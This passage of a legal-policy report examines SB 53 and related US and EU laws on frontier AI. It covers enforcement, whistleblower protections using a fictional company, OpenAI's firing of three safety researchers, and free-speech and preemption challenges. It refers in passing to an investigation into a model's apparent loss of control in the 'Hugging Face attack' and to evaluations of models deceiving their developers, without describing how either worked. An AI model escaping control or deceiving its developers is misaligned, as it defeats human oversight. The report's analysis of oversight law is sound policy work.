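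The Commission would also have difficulty acting on the Hugging Face attack, which came three weeks before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI would no doubt cite the Commission's promise to presume good faith from signatories in the first year. Neither problem would arise for incidents after 2 August.

The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. This argument is serious for the unreleased model but weaker for the public one, because Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development.

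In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC has no safety framework law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that it contained and monitored its models in a particular way, the FTC could compare that claim with the company's internal records. The subpoenas don't establish that either company made a false claim.

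### Using general law alongside a plan duty

Bonta probably had practical reasons to build the case on general law. That law lets him ask for court orders and profits, doesn't require him to prove a catastrophic risk, and avoids an argument over the meaning of OpenAI's discretionary framework. His choice doesn't show that an SB 53 claim would have failed.

A duty to publish a plan can still strengthen a case under more general laws, such as consumer protection law. To prove deception, a state needs a definite statement that it can compare with the facts. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they approach internal use, outside testing and security, so they can't avoid the comparison by staying silent. But vague wording in what they publish weakens a consumer protection case as much as a case under SB 53.

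General law is a poor substitute for early information. Bonta began a formal investigation only after the attack, and his subpoenas produced much less than he wanted. Developers may have sent Cal OES summaries of internal-use risks before July, but the office must restrict access to them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the information is of little use if it stays in an agency that can't act on it.

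A court applying general law also has to decide how much safety is enough. An appeal court in The Hague faced this problem in 2024 in a climate case against Shell. It held that the company had a duty to limit its emissions, but refused to order the 45% cut that the environmental group Milieudefensie wanted, because it couldn't derive a specific percentage for Shell from the available science. A San Francisco judge who agreed that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance would have to specify what OpenAI must do to make it safe. SB 53 sets no standard for containing a model during a test, so the judge would have to rely on expert evidence, industry practice or the commitments in OpenAI's own framework.

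## Are employees protected when they report a breach?

California protects employees who report a developer's breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not those who tell a journalist or an outside evaluator. SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers only staff who work on severe risks. Other employees depend on an older general law, which covers reports of violations but not of dangers that break no law. EU law protects more people, sometimes even if they go public, but it has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026.

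### Why the duty depends on insiders

Few people outside a company can tell whether its staff follow its published framework. If Harrow, the invented San Francisco company, ended outside testing after 150 of the 200 hours it had promised, it could still truthfully state in its transparency report that two outside teams took part. Only Harrow's staff and the testers would know about the missing 50 hours.

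Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to US senators in September that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether AI companies follow "even their own commitments to security and safety".

Detecting breaches of climate plans depends less on insiders than detecting breaches of AI safety frameworks. If a steelmaker promises to replace its blast furnaces and doesn't, the neighbours can see the old ones running, and the government can estimate the emissions from the fuel. Outsiders have no comparable way to see that an AI developer skipped a safety test.

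Insiders may also know about a problem long before the public does. For example, OpenAI detected irregular activity about two months before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack.

### Who can report under SB 53, and to whom

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 is in California's Labor Code and applies to every frontier developer, large or small. It protects *covered employees*, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who trains the models may not, even though the engineer could be the first to notice a problem.

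A covered employee can report either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53, for instance by not following its framework.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" this, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, but it must meet the threshold for catastrophic risk. The danger that a model could help someone kill ten people falls far below that threshold.

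The chapter defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the rest of SB 53 does, covering foundation models of any size, not just frontier models. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from a smaller model that doesn't require a safety framework.

Covered employees are protected when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for such a report or use a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent one.

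Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, is not on the list. A covered employee who reported a breach there would have to rely on general law for protection. The omission may be an oversight, but a careful employee would also send the report to the attorney general.

Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, he must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports he has reviewed. Until he first does so, the public won't know whether anyone has used the new protection.

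### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must give an employee who reports monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

Under the quarterly rule, a manager can't hide a complaint from the board indefinitely. Directors who are told that the company is ignoring its framework will also find it hard to claim later that they didn't know.

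An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause. Suppose a Harrow employee sincerely suspects, on thin evidence, that someone has disabled the monitoring of an internal model. She can report this anonymously, but in a team of six her manager may easily work out who she is. If the manager fires her, Harrow could argue that she isn't protected because she had no reasonable cause.

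### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for complaining. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue for a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers. They describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. They say almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

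SB 53 makes this easier by splitting the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, which need not be the main reason. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A vague reference to lost trust would probably not be enough.

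An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one reinstating her, while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding what is just, it must consider whether other covered employees will be afraid to speak (the *chilling effect*). An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court may make the developer pay her legal fees.

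SB 53's civil penalty doesn't apply to retaliation, so enforcement depends mostly on the employee. General California law adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000, a small sum for a large developer.

### What about everyone else at the company?

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), San Francisco Public Press reporter Jason Winshell criticised the enacted chapter, writing that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier version of the bill included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. The enacted chapter covers only employees with responsibility for such risks.

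SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 confirms that this protection covers employees outside its own narrow category who report violations of SB 53. Most of the rules on proof, temporary orders and legal fees in SB 53's whistleblower chapter also come from general law, so they already apply to other employees.

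Three people at Harrow might learn about the missing hours of testing:

- The head of model evaluations is a covered employee and can use either law.
- A finance clerk notices that the testers' invoices are too low. The clerk isn't a covered employee, but breaking the framework is a violation of law, so section 1102.5 protects a report to the attorney general.
- A self-employed tester on one of the outside teams knows exactly how long the work took. Neither law protects the tester, unless a court decides that Harrow was really the tester's employer.

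The reply is therefore good for most staff and poor for contractors, who often do the testing.

It is also incomplete for staff. Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, so the clerk has no protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help the signatories because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

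SB 53 gives ordinary staff some protection by requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks, so staff can report a broken commitment as a violation of the law. But a vague framework gives them fewer violations to report, and therefore less protection.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same category of covered employees, the same two subjects for reports, and the same anonymous channel with quarterly reports to directors and monthly updates. Employees can use the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

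The remedy is less clear. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, says California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, whereas the Illinois act expressly rules out private lawsuits. The civil penalties that Morrison Foerster lists don't cover retaliation. An employee fired by a developer in Illinois would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025, that act has covered good-faith reports of substantial dangers as well as violations, so she may not be much worse off.

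New York's amended RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower provisions. Wilson Sonsini, comparing the three laws, traces the Illinois protections only to California. New York employees depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is surprisingly strong. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report a suspected violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. They must normally try to notify the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

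Harrow's self-employed tester would therefore be safer reporting in New York than in California, even though only California has a special chapter. But New York doesn't require developers to run an anonymous reporting channel or to show their directors what employees have reported.

Connecticut has gone further than New York in protecting employees who report breaches. Wilson Sonsini says the state's AI law, SB 5, follows California's model. Its ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027.

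### The EU's general directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which already covers areas such as financial services and product safety, to reports of breaches of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began. During that year, someone who reported a developer to the AI Office couldn't rely on the Act for protection, though another EU rule or national law might have protected them.

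The directive protects employees, contractors, former workers, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, but people can go straight to an authority. If someone who reports a breach is dismissed or suffers another detriment, the law presumes it was retaliation and the employer has to prove otherwise. California's rule is harder for employees, who must first show that their report contributed to the employer's decision.

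Unlike the US laws, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person can go to the press if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to the authorities would probably be useless or lead to retaliation.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter listed whistleblower protection among the remaining legal gaps when they published their final text in July 2025. In their statement, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they asked the AI Office to create its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights that national channels give, including deadlines for a response. The office opened an online channel in November 2025. People who report a breach to an EU body qualify for the directive's protection on the same terms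 as those who report to a national authority.

The Code adds little binding protection. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and it lists not retaliating as only one of seven example indicators. Others include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and using anonymous surveys to check that staff feel able to raise concerns. A signatory that fired a whistleblower would have trouble claiming a healthy culture, but the Code gives the whistleblower no right to compensation.

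The non-retaliation indicator fills one gap, at least formally, because it covers reports to authorities about systemic risks, whereas the directive covers breaches of law. This difference may matter less in the EU than in California, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk. An employee who sees a serious unmitigated risk has therefore probably also seen a breach.

The directive takes effect through member states' laws, which is a serious limit because most leading developers are American. An engineer in San Francisco can report a breach to the AI Office, but would probably have no European remedy if a US employer fired her for it.

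### What climate whistleblowers would have had

The CSDDD extended the same directive's protection to people who reported breaches of the national laws implementing the CSDDD. It made no exception for Article 22, so someone who reported that a company had no transition plan or wasn't carrying one out should have been protected. The EU repealed Article 22 before anyone could use this protection.

It might have mattered a good deal, because national authorities had no specific task to check whether companies carried out their plans. A purchasing manager at a steelmaker could have told the authority that the company had never ordered the equipment in its plan, giving the authority a reason to investigate. A contractor at the plant would have had the same protection, which SB 53 doesn't give to contractors at an AI company.

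The surviving duty on banks has its own rule on reporting breaches, in the Capital Requirements Directive. Supervisors must have a mechanism for reporting breaches, and member states must protect bank employees who use it. A bank's risk analyst could therefore report that the bank had ignored its prudential transition plan.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
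| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies |
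| AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and others | A breach of the AI Act | The company, authorities including the AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| CSDDD as adopted, with the same directive | The same people | A breach of the CSDDD's duties, including Article 22 | The company, national authorities, and sometimes the public |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

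Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led a programme on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Emily Forlini of Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It hadn't disclosed the specific violations when she published *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

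The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department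 failed to act, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on a new model's design.

All three were probably covered employees under SB 53, because investigating a loss of control, evaluating whether models deceive their developers and assessing safety cases all address the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI might dispute this for Wang, whom Forlini describes as a program manager, but the definition depends on responsibilities, not job titles.

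The recipients are a bigger obstacle to protection. METR is a private nonprofit, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect what Korbak told it, even if he had described a clear breach of OpenAI's framework. New York's law wouldn't either. The EU directive would help only if METR had been running OpenAI's internal reporting channel, or if the disclosure had met the conditions for going public. The second condition fails because a confidential conversation with an evaluator is not a public disclosure. Korbak's best argument might be that OpenAI had authorised the conversations, but that argument concerns his employment and the company's policies, not whistleblower law.

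Balesni's discussions with other companies have the same problem. His conversations with OpenAI's board members and executives differ because some of those people presumably had authority over him. SB 53 would protect what he told them if he had reported a violation or a specific and substantial danger. General disagreement about how the industry should design its models probably wouldn't qualify.

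By Wang's account, the reason OpenAI gave for firing her did not involve a safety report. If she had separately told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its framework, a court could ask whether that report contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show clearly that it would have fired her over the email access alone. Its treatment of other employees with similar lapses would be important evidence.

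None of the US laws would protect an employee who leaked to The Information. The EU directive might, if one of the conditions for going public applied and the employee had good reason to think the design broke the AI Act.

The letter doesn't mention SB 53 or any report to the attorney general, and its authors don't claim that OpenAI fired them for reporting a violation. A retaliation claim under SB 53 would need evidence of such a report. Their concern about fear among former colleagues is still important, and SB 53 requires courts to consider that effect, but only after someone has brought a claim about a protected report.

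The case shows that the list of protected recipients fits poorly with how safety work is done. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the use of third parties, and OpenAI's most informative account of the July attack came from outside investigators. Yet an employee who speaks too frankly to such an investigator has less protection than one who calls the attorney general. Legislatures could add developer-appointed evaluators to the list and limit what they may pass on. Until then, developers could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may share, as Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to do.

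### A federal law?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover current employees, former employees and contractors. It would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. These provisions would close two of the gaps in California's law. The bill would protect only reports made to federal authorities, Congress or people inside the company, so it wouldn't have covered Korbak's conversations with METR either.

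Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress in August 2026 to expand the proposals before it. Their main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It's unclear whether SB 53 would have helped him, because it protects reports to particular authorities and colleagues, not a general freedom to warn the public.

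Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a broader AI safety bill in September. People familiar with the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to Alex LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). But whistleblower protection may not be a priority. The coalition that wrote to senators that month left it out of its minimum demands and listed it among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Grassley's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

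## Can the US laws survive free-speech and federal preemption challenges?

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act, and no federal statute overrides them. The closest precedent, a November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, suggests that states can make developers publish facts about their models, but that a duty to publish judgments about risk is easier to challenge in court.

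### Why courts treat facts and opinions differently

When a government makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what it can demand. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
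- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to *commercial speech*, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

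The leniency rests on the idea that commercial speech is valuable mainly because it informs customers, so a company has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about its product. A duty to state an opinion is more intrusive because the company may have to express a view it doesn't hold.

Courts disagree about which disclosures the lenient test covers. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that other subjects are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones, but courts have struck down cancer warnings on the ground that scientists disagreed about the risk.

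Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are especially relevant to safety frameworks. One blocked a California law that made social media companies report how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism and disinformation, but the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. The other concerned a law that required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" those risks.

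### The ruling on climate disclosure

California's SB 253 and SB 261, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, require climate reports from large companies that do business in the state. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three kinds of emissions. *Scope 1* emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, and *Scope 2* emissions come from the energy it buys. *Scope 3* covers other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers and customers.

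SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them. It resembles an AI safety framework duty more closely than SB 253 does. The court estimated in its opinion that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

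The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* reports that the district court dismissed the Clean Air Act and interstate commerce claims. In August 2025, the court refused to block either law on free-speech grounds. On 18 November 2025, six weeks before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal, but left SB 253 in force.

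The court ruled on 9 November 2026, and treated each kind of disclosure differently.

California may, for now, require companies to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The Ninth Circuit majority considered these reports commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison with "product warnings in capital markets". The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient test was available. It accepted studies finding that similar mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

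California's Scope 3 reporting requirement probably violates the First Amendment. Scope 3 emissions come from other companies, so the Ninth Circuit didn't consider the reports commercial speech, and it applied strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect data from their suppliers or rely on industry averages, and that the court thought neither was accurate enough. California also had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

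SB 261 as a whole is probably unconstitutional. It requires companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. All three judges agreed that this forced companies to share "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). Judge Mark Bennett, who had also joined the 2024 social media decision, would have blocked SB 253 as well.

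The preliminary ruling decides only which claims are likely to succeed. The district court still has to hear the full case and decide whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could fall too, even though the first reports under them were due the day after the ruling. WilmerHale expected further review, with a request for rehearing generally due by about 23 November.

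### How much of a framework is fact?

A framework and its transparency reports contain all these kinds of statements. The table applies the court's reasoning to four sentences that Harrow, the fictional San Francisco company, might publish.

| Harrow's statement | Closest comparison | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "We released this model on 15 March, and it produces text and images." | Scope 1 emissions | Safe |
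| "Two outside teams each tested our safeguards for 200 hours." | Scope 1 emissions | Probably safe |
| "We add these safeguards before releasing any model that passes our biological threshold." | Existing moderation policies | Uncertain, but better than even odds for the state |
| "We judge that this model adds little to the risk of a biological attack." | SB 261's risk reports | Most at risk |

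The third statement matters most, since a framework consists mainly of such procedures. It describes what Harrow has decided to do with its own product, and that decision is a fact even though Harrow will act on it later. A customer who connects Harrow's model to its systems, or an investor who may lose money if Harrow withholds a release, has a commercial reason to know about that decision. Unlike a company writing an SB 261 report, Harrow doesn't have to predict what legislatures or courts will do.

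But SB 53 requires Harrow to write a policy about a danger the legislature has defined, not just to disclose a policy it already has. Even if Harrow's founders think catastrophic AI risk is science fiction, they must publish protocols for managing it, and they could object that this forces them to treat the state's view as serious. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. SB 53 only partly follows the first recommendation.

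A challenger could also apply the reasoning about Scope 3 to SB 53. Most of the catastrophes the law covers would involve an outsider, such as a terrorist misusing a model, so assessing the risk depends on what outsiders might do. California would answer that Harrow has the relevant evidence itself because it built the model, ran the tests and chose the safeguards, whereas a manufacturer has to ask its suppliers for their emissions.

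California would have more trouble with evidence. For its climate rules, it could cite studies showing that Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduces emissions. No comparable study shows that published frameworks prevent AI catastrophes, and the events are too rare for one to be likely soon. The state would do better to rely on its interest in informing customers and investors. That interest helped the Scope 1 and 2 rules survive, but SB 53's findings mostly concern public safety and transparency.

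California could also argue that disclosure prevents misleading claims. The court rejected this argument in the climate case because the record didn't show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. California may have better evidence about AI if it proves its allegation that OpenAI gave customers false assurances about testing, but one company's conduct would be limited evidence about a whole industry.

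The ruling binds federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois. The appeals court that covers New York has long applied the lenient *Zauderer* test even to disclosure rules that aren't meant to prevent deceptive advertising, which should help the RAISE Act. But New York's law compels more speech than California's, because it requires frameworks to describe each topic "in detail".

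### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The Ninth Circuit is already considering an AI disclosure law, California's AB 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it.

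xAI sued over California's training data disclosure law on 29 December 2025. It claims that the law violates the Constitution because it compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the required data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports.

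xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. Outside groups have filed briefs too. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break the large companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

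A loss for California would be more informative about frameworks than a win. Training-data summaries describe the past and contain few judgments, so if the court doesn't treat them as commercial speech, it is unlikely to treat frameworks that way. If California wins, SB 53's basic transparency reports will look secure, but a challenger could still argue that frameworks are closer to the disclosures required by SB 261.

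xAI's trade-secrets claim against AB 2013 is harder to apply to SB 53. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which reduces their grounds for claiming that the state has taken their property. The redactions make SB 53 easier to defend, though they also make it less useful to the public. AB 2013 also applies to models released since 2022, including those released before the law existed, which may strengthen xAI's argument that it expected to keep the information secret.

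### Why nobody has challenged the frontier laws

The largest developers had little to gain from suing over SB 53, because most were already publishing frameworks and the law lets them choose the contents. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't challenge AB 2013 either. Both posted summaries, and OpenAI's was particularly general, according to Sokhansanj.

This could change quickly. A trade association could sue on its members' behalf, as the Chamber of Commerce did over climate disclosure. A developer could also wait until the attorney general seeks a penalty, then argue in its defence that the law is invalid. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies mainly on older laws, so the question may never come up in that case.

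Under SB 53's severability clause, the rest of the act should survive if a court strikes down part of it. A California court would still ask whether the remaining text made sense grammatically, whether it worked without the missing part, and whether the legislature would have wanted it. If a court rejected only the duty to publish the framework, the words "write, implement, comply with" could remain, and the attorney general could subpoena the document to check compliance. Whether the legislature would have wanted that is harder to answer, because it called the law the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and might not have wanted a secret framework.

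The whistleblower protections and the duty to report incidents to the state could operate without a published framework. The ban on false statements has a different defence, which is that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

### What the federal government can do

*Preemption* means that valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt a state law expressly, or by regulating a field so fully that it leaves no room for the states. A state law is also preempted if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals. Every form of preemption requires a federal law, and Congress has passed none on frontier AI safety.

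President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws doesn't fill the gap. A president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute. The order instead told:

- the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws
- the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment
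- federal agencies to consider withholding some grants, including certain broadband money, from states with such laws
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones
- White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

A national disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission would be the most direct threat to SB 53. But an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the commission's powers concern communications. It would have difficulty explaining why those powers cover a developer's plans for preventing biological attacks.

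The task force has to persuade a court like any other litigant. One possible argument, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, looks weak against SB 53, which treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The free-speech argument is stronger, particularly after the climate ruling. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over any of the three frontier acts.

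Withholding federal money could influence a state without a court ruling, but Congress must have authorised the funding conditions. Those conditions would pressure legislators rather than developers, who would have to keep complying until the state changed its law.

### What Congress might do

Congress could end the state framework duties by passing a law that preempts them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The executive order called for a new proposal to preempt conflicting state laws. Its listed exceptions included child safety and states' own purchasing of AI, but not catastrophic risk.

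Proposals in Congress since then differ in what would replace state law. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules on the training of high-impact models. Those rules would overlap more with AB 2013 than with SB 53. The Senate negotiations among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune concern AI safety more directly, but they had not produced a law by early December 2026. Any bill, including Grassley's whistleblower bill, will lapse if it is still pending in early January.

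For developers, what a federal law requires matters as much as whether it preempts state law. A statute that required frameworks and audits nationally would replace three similar state duties with one, but a moratorium on state laws that added no federal duties would leave developers free to drop their frameworks, except where EU law required them.

SB 53 says it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, which only restates the Constitution. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which could matter if, say, a defence contract forbade disclosures that the state required.

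Under the third provision, which covers incident reports, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also violates SB 53, so California can still seek a penalty. However, the federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could lose information. Only Illinois would also accept a federal standard in place of its framework duty.

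EU law faces neither challenge in this form. The First Amendment doesn't apply, and the AI Act is itself EU-level law, which overrides conflicting national rules. A developer could still invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but both rights allow proportionate limits. The developer would also have less to object to, since it gives the full Framework to the AI Office and not to the public. An EU plan duty is more vulnerable to EU legislators than to such legal challenges, as the repeal of Article 22 showed.

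### The best case on each side

Defenders of the state laws can argue that SB 53 mainly regulates conduct. A developer must assess its models and carry out its safeguards, and publication lets others check that it has. The state doesn't supply the wording, require a warning that AI is dangerous or ask the company to support regulation. Because the requirements are loose enough for a developer to promise little, it can also avoid saying anything it doesn't believe. A group asking a court to strike down the whole law before enforcement would have to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the lawful ones, which is harder because many of the required disclosures are simple facts.

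Opponents would start with the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision on a children's safety law. That law required businesses to assess a risk from their products and plan how to reduce it, and the court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports were confidential. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which is uncomfortably similar. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it couldn't encourage voluntary publication or collect the frameworks companies had already posted. The court suggested alternatives of this kind in the climate case.

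California's best reply is that the children's law dealt with harmful content and so pushed companies to judge and restrict other people's speech, while SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The distinction isn't perfect, because a model's instructions for making a pathogen are also harmful content, but preventing mass casualties is a stronger and less contested interest than deciding what children should read.

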